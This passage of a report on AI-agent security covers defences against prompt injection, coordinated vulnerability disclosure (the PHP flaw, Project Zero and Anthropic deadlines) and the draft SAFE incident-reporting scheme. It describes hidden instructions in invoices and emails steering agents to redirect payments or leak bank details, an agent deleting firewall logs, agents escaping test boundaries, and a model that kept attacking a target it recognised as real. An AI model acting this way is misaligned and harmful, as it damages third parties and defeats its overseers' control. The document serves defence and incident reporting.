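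The software that isolates an agent can have its own flaws, as OpenAI found in July. CoSAI recommends testing before each run that the isolation works, and raising an alarm whenever it blocks an agent, because otherwise nobody would know to investigate. CoSAI also warns that data could leak through any permitted connection, including the connection to the model.

### Human approval for consequential actions

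All the guidance recommends that a person confirm actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need confirmation. At the furniture maker, a clerk might have to approve any payment above a certain amount and any change to a supplier's account.

Whether this stops the attack depends on what the clerk sees. The clerk is likely to approve a request that reads "Pay timber supplier, invoice 1182", but might phone the supplier if the screen also shows that the account was changed this morning on the strength of an email. Nobody would review payments below the threshold, so an attacker might send several small invoices. The Frontier Model Forum worries about users clicking through so many requests that approval creates only an "illusion of oversight".

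There are few measurements of this. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of bad requests and becomes less careful as requests pile up. When the reviewer was the only safeguard, an attacker in full control of the model got a severe action approved in every simulated case. Without fatigue, this still happened in 93% of cases, because someone who misses one request in ten will eventually miss one that matters. Adding the reviewer to the strictest automatic check reduced the remaining harm by 62%, but required roughly one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

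These figures rest on assumptions about how people behave, and no real clerks took part. But the arithmetic of repeated requests depends little on the details, and it supports a simple measure included in the simulation, in which the system automatically refuses any further approval requests after a set number in one task.

### Logs that can reconstruct an action

The furniture maker needs a log to tell how far the damage from an attack goes, even though the log doesn't stop the attack. In one of Alhindi's runs, the agent changed the bank accounts on record for two suppliers as well as the one named in the invoice. An investigator who corrected only the named supplier's record would have left the other two wrong.

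CoSAI recommends recording, for each significant action, which agent acted, which user it acted for, what it did, what it acted on, whether the system allowed it, and which version of the policy applied. A common reference number should link all the steps of one job. The furniture maker could then follow the trail from the payment back to the change of account, and from there to the document the agent had just read. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026* notes that most deployments cannot yet trace authorization through a chain of agents and tools.

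The agent must not be able to edit the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend keeping agents in areas where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. CoSAI also wants logs that reveal tampering, for example by chaining entries together so that an altered entry no longer matches the next one.

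The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. The logs also contain sensitive material, in this case supplier contracts and bank details. None of the experiments measured whether better logs make investigations faster or more accurate.

### Vetting of third-party components

The furniture maker probably bought the tool that turns scanned invoices into text. An attacker who took over that tool could add instructions to any invoice, including those from honest suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool is dangerous both as malicious software and as a source of text that goes straight to the model.

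The agencies recommend a registry of trusted components, an allow-list of specific versions, and a software bill of materials (a list of everything a product contains). The Forum describes directories of vetted tools and sandbox tests for any tool not listed in them. CoSAI published a paper on signing AI models in September 2025, according to its *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026). A signature lets a buyer confirm that a file came from its maker and hasn't been altered, but the file can still be unsafe.

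Vetting usually happens once, but tools change with every update. A component can also be secure and still have too much access. *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an agent integration gave an attacker ten days of access to more than 700 companies' Salesforce environments without triggering an alert. Such cases show why the advice is needed, but they can't show how many attacks a registry or a bill of materials would have prevented.

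### A way to stop and roll back

Suppose the furniture maker notices a run of payments to an unfamiliar account. CoSAI would have the company's security staff revoke or narrow the agent's credentials, or turn off automatic payments and have people approve each one. Any authority the agent had passed to other agents should end too. For powerful agents, CoSAI also requires gateways that "fail closed", meaning they refuse a request when they cannot determine whether to allow it.

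Stopping an agent can disrupt legitimate work, so a partial stop is useful. Alhindi's design can halt one agent while the others continue. Hagverdiyev gave each model one more chance after its request was refused, and its next step was safe and valid in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. So refusing a request may be enough to get some agents back to work, while others need a restart.

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return it to known good behavior. This restores only the software, so the furniture maker would still have to restore its supplier records and ask the bank to recall the money, which may be gone. It should also check the agent's memory, because the Forum warns that false information stored there can influence decisions long after the original document has disappeared. The advice on rollback is expert judgment, though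 a company can test much of it in a drill.

### How far the measurements reach

Experiments most strongly support restricting which functions an agent may use and the details of its requests. There is also plenty of data on instructions, training and filters, but the results vary by model and get worse when attackers adapt. The figures on human approval come from simulation. For separate identities, logs, vetting and rollback, companies have to rely on experience with other software and the record of past incidents.

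Even the stronger results come from favorable conditions. Alhindi tested one older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the experiments by Hagverdiyev and by Aljumaily and colleagues used small models. The choice of model matters less for permissions than for filters, since a service that blocks a request will block it from any model. But a more capable model may be better at finding harmful uses for the functions it is allowed to use. In each experiment, someone also knew the task in advance and could write permissions to fit it. The Frontier Model Forum lists permissions that change with the task as an open research problem, particularly for recurring work, where constantly granting and revoking them would remove much of the convenience.

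*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* contains no measurements of its own. It describes reliable validation of agent security as "nearly impossible" because current tests are weak. That is too pessimistic about single controls, which researchers have tested repeatably, but it is fair for complete systems, because none of these experiments tested all eight controls together against determined attackers.

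### Where the advice differs

The documents all recommend least privilege, human approval and monitoring, with several layers of protection because any one of them may fail. They differ on identity systems. CoSAI wants companies to extend their existing ones rather than build a separate system for agents. The Frontier Model Forum considers identity unresolved, because those systems are built for predictable software acting for one known user. A company can follow CoSAI's advice now and expect to make changes later.

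The agencies and CoSAI also differ over using agents to check other agents. The agencies suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with policy, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. CoSAI lists collusion between agents as a threat and insists on enforcement at the tool or database. Alhindi's experiment supports CoSAI's position, since a checking agent that reads the same invoice can be misled by the same note. A second agent is still useful as a source of extra warnings, provided its approval alone can never release a payment.

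The largest disagreement is over which jobs to give agents at all. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains OWASP's principle of "least agency" as granting only the autonomy that a safe, limited task requires. The Forum leaves companies to weigh security against usefulness. CoSAI puts financial operations in its highest risk class and applies its full set of controls to them, including human involvement, but its example agent still pays small invoices by itself. The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the furniture maker could let an agent sort its invoices, but a person would still pay them.

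## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the established way to get a flaw repaired in the software that enforces an AI agent's limits. The product's maker learns of the flaw before the public does. The practice is much older than AI agents, so it has written standards, customary deadlines and some research on its effects. Its customs began to change in 2026, when AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them.

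### Roles and standards

CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines five roles in coordinated disclosure. The finder discovers the flaw. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. Deployers must install the patch. A coordinator helps the others work together, for example when a vendor doesn't answer or when many vendors share a flaw. One organization can hold several roles, and CERT/CC has held all five over the years.

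Many deployers get their software through intermediaries. A web-hosting company may get the programming language PHP from a Linux distribution, which gets it from the PHP project. These intermediaries need a fix early enough to prepare their own versions, but each one that knows about the flaw could leak it.

Two international standards address the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, such as checking a report and developing a fix. The CERT/CC guide adapts its phases from ISO/IEC 30111 and also advises finders and coordinators. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has guidance for flaws that affect many vendors at once, where one vendor's early release can expose the other vendors' customers.

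### One flaw from discovery to patch

In October 2026, the PHP project fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. The disclosure of the more serious flaw, now called CVE-2026-109618, shows each step of the process.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that in 2024 a developer fixing a problem found in an outside audit noticed signs of a deeper one. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs. Because the team decided by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and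 another firm, Wiz, reported a further line of attack on August 24.

A report has to be private to give the vendor any advantage over attackers. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asks finders to use a confidential form on GitHub and not to post a public reminder if the team is slow to reply, since that would reveal the flaw. The best reports include the PHP version, a very short script that triggers the problem, and an explanation of what an attacker would gain.

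Acknowledgment means only that someone has received the report. The vendor then tries to reproduce the problem on its own machines. On the PHP team, which includes Daubois, a person must attempt this before the reporter gets a verdict. The team also checks whether the problem falls within its security policy, because many genuine bugs are of no use to an attacker.

Writing the fix took much longer. According to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), developers opened the proposed fix on September 25 and finished it on October 18. It changed 390 files because the flaw was in how PHP manages memory.

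All this happened under an embargo, a period in which those who know of a vulnerability agree not to publish it. The project gave distributors the patch in advance so that their customers could update as soon as the vulnerability was announced. Everyone was to wait until 11 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, October 22.

The flaw also needed a CVE, a public identifier that vendors, news sites and scanning software can all use to refer to the same vulnerability. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers. The PHP Group has been one since 2019, so it can number flaws in its own code. Many smaller projects rely on GitHub, where, Daubois writes, some reviews now take weeks. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun appointing numbering authorities as well, which spreads the work but raises the risk of giving one flaw two numbers.

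The last document is the advisory, which lists the affected versions, the severity of the flaw, where to get the fix and what users can do if they can't install it yet. PHP rated this flaw 9.2 out of 10. It published the advisory and the patched versions on October 21, which was 71 days after Calif's report.

CERT/CC treats deployment as a separate phase because a patch protects only those who install it. PHP no longer supports versions before 8.2, so users of those versions got no patch from the project. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Cisco's Talos research group estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

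### How the PHP embargo broke

The release came a day early because the news leaked. On October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Someone had posted the news anonymously on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots remained after the post was gone. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who leaked the news had not known about the restrictions. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP Foundation could not release the fix immediately because developers were still packaging it.

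The rumors were right that the flaws were severe, but they were a poor guide to what to do. Daubois found that the most repeated workaround was for the less severe flaw, so an administrator who followed it could have believed a server was safe while it was still exposed to the worse one.

Early on October 21, the software distributor Chainguard shipped the fix to its customers before the official release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while all other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argued that those reports did not hold up.

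The evidence that attacks began before the patches is mixed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. If so, the embargo was protecting users from some attackers but not others. But the foundation examined several attack programs circulating on October 20 and found none that worked. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, they were a reason for all distributors to release together. By releasing alone, Chainguard protected its own customers but increased the risk to other distributors' customers.

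Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patches came out, though much of it seems to have failed. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reports that, as of October 26, the known successes were against a researcher's decoy servers. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. PHP's patches were a week old by then, but owners of firewalls that contain PHP may have to wait for the manufacturer to pass on the fix.

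### Why finders set deadlines

A vendor that learns privately of a flaw may feel little pressure to fix it quickly. The fix costs money and can delay other work, and customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain. A publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. It also limits how long users go without a warning, which matters if somebody else has already found the same flaw. But publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and their victims are usually the vendor's customers, who had no say in the delay.

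Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Each of its reports includes the date when the details will become public (Project Zero, 2019). The team has adjusted the rule several times. After publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed by the deadline, it added a 14-day grace period in 2015 for vendors with a patch already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020 it switched to publishing on day 90 even when the patch came earlier, which gave vendors time to fix flaws thoroughly and get the patches installed.

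From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero kept the details private for another 30 days while users installed the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90 and no grace period, Project Zero published the details immediately. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days.

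In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would publish part of each report within about a week (Willis, 2025). It would name the vendor and product and give the date of the report and its deadline, but disclose nothing about the flaw. Downstream suppliers could then prepare for a fix. Attackers can also learn from the notice where to look, which mattered less when an expert needed months to find a flaw in a well-studied product.

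### Does publication speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure led them to patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

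The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the share of flaws from 2001 to 2003 that remained unpatched over time. In these raw survival curves, publicly disclosed flaws were not patched faster than others. This need not contradict Arora and colleagues, because finders may be more likely to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws first. A fair comparison has to adjust for severity and type of vendor, so the 29-day figure depends on a statistical model as well as on the records.

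The estimate is also more than twenty years old in substance, and it concerns actual publication, whereas a 90-day policy works mostly through the threat of publication. The best-known figure for such a policy comes from Project Zero, which said around the start of 2020 that vendors met its deadline for 97.7% of reports, according to Security Magazine. That is consistent with deadlines working, but there is no comparison group of vendors that received equally good reports without a deadline.

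Publishing working attack code is different from publishing a description of the flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited vulnerabilities. Releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Because the sample contained only exploited flaws, it can't show how often early publication does no harm. Still, a finder who wants to pressure a vendor has little reason to include the attack code.

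In 2024 the team had no outside deadline for fixing the PHP flaw, and its work stalled over a choice between imperfect fixes. A deadline might have forced the choice. The fix became the foundation's top security priority when the reports arrived in August 2026, but those reports also proved how dangerous the flaw was, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines alone.

### More findings than people can check

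AI has made it easy to find flaws and even easier to write reports about them. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports because they described no vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. A person looked at each closed report, about seven for every CVE. Daubois notes that ruling out a false report from a model takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

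Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

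The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This rate is far higher than PHP's but not directly comparable, because the firms count a finding as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, whereas PHP closes duplicates. The firms have also examined only about a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing the most serious, so nobody knows how many of the rest are real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

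Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. Patching seems to be at least as tight a bottleneck, since maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. That share should rise because some reports are recent, but someone has to keep each unpatched finding secret. Anthropic's public ledger provides some accountability for these secret findings. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal the flaw. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account.

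Vulnerabilities also stay secret for less time than they used to. The simultaneous reports from Calif and OpenAI show how easily two teams can now find the same flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers can use similar models. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor repaired. Silvanovich suggests assuming that attackers can turn a patch into an attack instantly, and calls this assumption reasonable though imperfect. Updating monthly is therefore much more dangerous than it was when an expert needed days or weeks to make the comparison.

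### A head start for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, for defensive work. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan among the partners. Anthropic limited access to give the partners time to search their own products and the open-source code they depended on before attackers had anything comparable.

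At first, participants had to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics said this left smaller organizations exposed, and US Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no one should be "contractually restricted from warning others". Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic relented in May and let participants share findings with outsiders if they followed responsible disclosure practices. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately pressed for the same change.

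The original rule did not distinguish between keeping a flaw secret until there is a patch, which protects everyone who uses the product, and keeping it within a group of partners after that, which protects only the partners. The head start was also only two months, less than the 90 days that vendors then had to fix a single flaw. It ended on June 9, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

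### HAWK and the case for immediate publication

An embargo makes sense when people are using the flawed product. HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on July 28, 2026, describes an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview found with one researcher in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength in bits. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so the attack reduced that work by far more than half.

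HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Since no bank or government relied on HAWK, publishing the attack gave attackers nothing to break into. It also kept others from building on a weak design. If the same attack had worked on a signature scheme already built into phones and payment cards, replacing the scheme would have taken years, and a disclosure deadline of only days would have been hard to justify.

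### Deadlines for flaws that AI models find

In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both decided that a 90-day disclosure deadline was too long. On November 13, Google's Project Zero dropped its grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch, and set dates for shortening the deadline. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. OpenAI has no fixed deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), publication usually requires the vendor's or maintainer's consent, with exceptions such as active attacks or a vendor that fails to act diligently.

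| Policy | Time before publication | Extra time for the fix | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | 90 days | 14 days if a patch was nearly ready | 30 days |
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero now | 90 days, then 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | Rare exceptions | None |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Usually 30 days for full technical details |
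| OpenAI | No fixed time | Case by case | No fixed time |

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how much a flaw's severity should matter. Anthropic wants the worst flaws fixed first and generally accepts the maintainer's view of their severity. Silvanovich replies that severity affects the damage a flaw can do but not the chance that attackers will find it, so Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a volunteer project with forty reports waiting. Project Zero's is simpler to automate and leaves nothing to negotiate, which matters to a team that can no longer discuss every bug with every vendor.

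Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about waiting to publish details after a patch. Silvanovich considers the wait pointless, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and harmful if it makes users feel safe. Anthropic waits 30 days so that users can update before detailed instructions appear. A short wait probably still helps, because not every attacker has a strong model or the skill to use it, and the PHP attacks took some days to succeed.

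The vendors that Project Zero consulted also worried that an abrupt cut to the disclosure deadline would make flaws public before they had improved their repair process. Tight deadlines might lead them to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones from other finders, and a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in steps. Anthropic instead tries to reduce the load on maintainers. Under its policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding, the report includes a candidate patch where possible, and Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

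A deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they believe the finder will keep to it. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Delaying publication may have been right in each case, but maintainers who have seen one deadline slip have reason to doubt a shorter one. OpenAI avoids this problem by not promising a date, but this removes most of the pressure on vendors.

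The PHP flaw shows how hard the new limits would be to meet. A 30-day limit, counted from Calif's report, would have expired on September 10. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved the date to September 24, one day before PHP's developers opened their proposed fix. A 60-day limit would have expired on October 10, before the work was finished. More pressure would hardly have helped, because several people were already working on the fix full time, eventually through weekends. Both policies allow exceptions, and such a deep flaw in such a widely used language would probably have received one. Without an exception, a 30-day deadline would have left PHP's users to rely on a workaround for almost six weeks.

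## What the SAFE draft would require members to report, and when

Reporting under SAFE would begin with an event, such as a member's agent breaking into another company's system, rather than with a flaw in a product, as in coordinated disclosure. The member would then have to notify that company, any customers whose data was exposed, the exchange and eventually the public, each by a different deadline.

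These duties would apply only to organizations that choose to join, and it is unclear how binding they would be. Axios writes that members "would agree to" report, while Cybersecurity Dive writes that they "would be expected to". In a technical standard, a member can skip a step marked "should" and still claim to comply, but not one marked "must". The reported terms include no penalty for a late report, which is consistent with the Linux Foundation's description of SAFE as a scheme for learning rather than enforcement.

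Nobody could file a report when the draft came out. *What Is SAFE?*, a post by the security vendor Secure.com, pointed out that SAFE had no launch date and no system to report to. As of early December, there is no sign that the alliance has adopted or replaced the draft, so the terms below could still change.

### Four kinds of reportable event

The SAFE draft would require members to report an AI system that accesses, exploits or disrupts a third party's system without authorization. Members would also report access to a third party's confidential information, and an agent's escape from the boundary its operator set, such as a test environment, if the escape affects a third party. The last reportable event is continued probing of a production target, meaning a live system in ordinary use, after the operator suspects that the agent has exceeded its authorized scope. Axios' summary of the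 draft covers most of this but leaves out disruption and the boundary escape.

These conditions concern what happened, so two people with the same logs should usually agree on whether an event qualifies. LawAI, a legal research group, criticizes state AI laws for making basic incident reports depend on harder questions, such as whether an event indicates a greater risk to the public or amounts to deception. A company's lawyers could debate those questions for much longer than they could debate whether its agent logged in to someone else's server.

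Continued probing is the only one of these events that doesn't require the agent to succeed. An agent that tried a hundred passwords on a live server and failed would qualify, provided that its operator, and not just the model, already suspected a problem. In Anthropic's tests, a model recognized that its target was real and carried on before anyone at Anthropic knew. That case would still be reportable because the model got in, but if it had failed, an operator who wasn't watching would not have had to report the attempt.

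All four conditions also require a third party. The accounting firm's leak meets this requirement because the bank details belong to its clients. The furniture maker's loss probably doesn't, because its agent changed the company's own records and sent its own money to a thief, without entering anyone else's system. A prompt injection that steals money could therefore fall outside the duty to report.

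Brandon James Allen, head of cyber defense at the security company Mitiga, argues in the company's *SAFE Explained* that the scope should go beyond harm to third parties, because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. Allen adds that an incident can also be an action the AI failed to take. Mitiga sells tools for investigating such incidents, but the furniture maker's case shows that the gap exists.

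Under a wider duty, a company whose coding agents delete the wrong file every week would also spend a lot of time on reports that teach others little. It seems better to keep the duty narrow and let members report internal failures voluntarily. SiliconANGLE describes SAFE as a channel for "agent misbehavior" as well as for incidents, so the draft may already allow this.

### Why intent and mistaken beliefs would not matter

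"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the text that Axios quotes. A belief that an environment was simulated "may explain an incident", but the member would still have to report the incident.

This rule avoids the question of whose intent was behind an incident, which nobody can answer quickly. When an agent attacks a real company, the intent might be that of the user, the operator, an outsider who planted an instruction or, if models can be said to have intent, the model. In every case, the victim needs to replace its stolen passwords. SAFE would therefore cover a leak caused by an attacker's email, a kind of leak that the US agencies' category of "control incident" mostly excludes.

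An exemption for simulated environments would have excused several of the cases that came to light shortly before and after the draft, including Anthropic's and Meta's. In such cases, the mistaken belief that the environment was simulated is the most useful part of the report, because it gives other laboratories a reason to check whether their own instructions match their network settings.

Members would not have to report access that the system's owner had authorized. If a bank hires a security firm to attack its systems with an agent, the firm would not have to report access within the agreed limits. A tester who sincerely but wrongly believed it had permission would presumably still have to report.

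### Which near misses would count

Axios reports that members would report "certain near misses", but no published account of the draft explains which ones. This may be the most important gap in the reported terms. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Krell's reasoning is that the press covers successful break-ins, whereas a failed attempt by an agent to get past a boundary "never gets published".

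In a May brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) urged more restraint, writing that not every anomaly, near miss or false alarm will meet the threshold for a formal report and that reporting schemes need clearly scoped definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cautions that its working definition of incidents, which includes near misses, may not be workable as it stands.

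The draft could define a reportable near miss as an incident that only one remaining safeguard, or luck, kept from becoming one of the four reportable events. The accounting firm would report the forward that an employee refused to confirm and the one that failed because a password had expired. It would not report the thousands of hostile messages its filter discards, as long as other safeguards were in place in case the filter missed one.

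However, this test might exclude Krell's probing agent if the first of several barriers stopped it. SAFE could collect such cases in periodic summaries, which would reveal a pattern across companies without requiring a separate report for every failed attempt.

### The deadlines

Axios reported most of the deadlines below, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the one for exposed customers. Neither outlet mentions the 14-day advisory or the weekly updates.

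| Deadline | Who would hear | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The affected organization | Notice of the event |
| 72 hours | Customers with exposed data | Notice of a "credible" exposure |
| Four business days | SAFE | A first, confidential report |
| 14 days, when warranted | A wider group of customers | An advisory |
| 30 days, when appropriate | The public | A preliminary factual report |
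| 90 days | Not specified in press accounts | The status of repairs |
| Weekly, while material risk remains | Not specified in press accounts | Machine-readable updates |

Suppose a SAFE member sells the accounting firm its mail agent and learns of the leak at 9 a.m. on a Friday. It would tell the firm as soon as it could. The clients would have to hear by 9 a.m. on Monday, because their 72 hours include the weekend. The report to SAFE would be due the following Thursday, because only business days count for that deadline. This order makes sense, since the clients can still warn their banks, while other companies can usually wait a few days to learn from the leak.

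TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary from an AI company, gives the first deadline as "immediately" rather than as soon as possible. A member that needed two days to work out whose server its agent had entered could report as soon as possible but not immediately. It is also unclear whether sending a notice is enough if the member cannot reach the victim. When Anthropic published its account, it had still not reached one of its models' three victims.

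Machine-readable updates are structured data that security software can load without manual retyping, such as a list of internet addresses to block. They would be most useful while stolen credentials still worked or an agent was still running. But they add to the reporting burden. In the first two weeks of a serious incident, a member could have to send a notice to the victim, a notice and an advisory to its customers, a report to SAFE, and one or two weekly updates. A large software vendor has staff for this, but a small one would need the same people to write the reports and try to contain the incident.

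The four-day report will also tend to contain little detail. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, says that disclosure rules such as the US securities regulator's (SEC's) four-day deadline encourage companies to share the minimum. He thinks SAFE can work only if its purpose is learning and engineers rather than lawyers shape the discussion. Since SAFE's deadline is about as short as the SEC's, the lawyers preparing a company's SEC disclosure may well write its first SAFE report that same week. The draft would do better to treat the first report as an alert and expect the explanation later.

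The SAFE draft's 90-day deadline is weaker than the one in Project Zero's old policy. Project Zero usually published a flaw if the vendor had not fixed it by day 90, but a SAFE member could simply report on day 90 that repairs were unfinished.

### Exceptions for security, legal and investigative reasons

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft makes the 30-day public report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A security constraint might be an unpatched flaw that the report would reveal, and a legal one might be a court order or a privacy law. An investigative constraint could arise if the police were secretly monitoring an attacker.

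The quoted exception applies to publication, so a member with a good reason not to publish would apparently still have to report confidentially to SAFE. However, the Linux Foundation also promises that SAFE will respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. Many software contracts forbid vendors from sharing customers' data. If such a clause overrides the duty to report, members could avoid much of it through contracts they wrote themselves.

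The legal constraint could also expand, because a public account of a failure can help someone sue the company that wrote it, and a cautious lawyer could therefore find a legal reason to delay almost any report. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that exceptions to publishing SAFE's lessons should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. Under his proposal, the company involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. The same conditions would suit the 30-day report. The time limit is probably the most useful of them, because it would make a member justify the delay again as the patch came out or the police finished their work.

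### What members would have to preserve

TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence that members would have to preserve after a reportable event. Together, TinyFish and Axios name seven.

| Evidence | Question it answers | In the accounting firm's leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What instructions reached the agent, and from whom? | The firm's own instructions and the email with the hidden order |
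| Traces (step-by-step records of a run) | What happened, in what order? | The agent read the email, then began looking for bank details |
| Tool calls | What did the agent ask other software to do? | One mailbox search and one message to an outside address |
| Identities | Which agent acted, and for which user? | The mail agent, working for one of the partners |
| Permissions | What could the agent do? | Open the whole mailbox and write to anyone |
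| Credentials | Which keys did it use, and does anyone need to replace them? | The access key to the mailbox |
| Human approvals and interventions | Did a person agree, refuse or step in? | Nobody had to approve outgoing mail |

An investigator would need the tool calls, prompts and permissions together to explain the leak. The tool calls alone would suggest that the agent had decided to forward bank details. Only the prompts show that a stranger asked for it, and the permissions show why the request worked. The investigator would also want to know which versions of the model and harness were running, what the agent had stored in memory and what network activity was recorded. The remaining two categories may cover some of this.

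These records matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because, as Krell notes, agents' failures often don't repeat reliably. An engineer who gives the same agent the same email a day later may see it behave well, so the trace of the original run may be the only proof of what happened.

But a member can preserve only what it has recorded. Anthropic was able to search its old test runs because it had kept them. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found evidence in July of a break-in in April. Parnes suggests that security chiefs ask how much of SAFE's evidence they could produce if one of their agents had gone rogue yesterday. If the alliance wants members to be able to produce most of it, the draft needs a minimum standard for logging before an incident.

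TinyFish goes further and argues that the evidence list determines which incidents exist, because an event without the listed evidence becomes "institutionally invisible". This claim is too strong for break-ins, because a victim can find traces in its own logs, although the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. It is more accurate for near misses, which have no victim to notice them.

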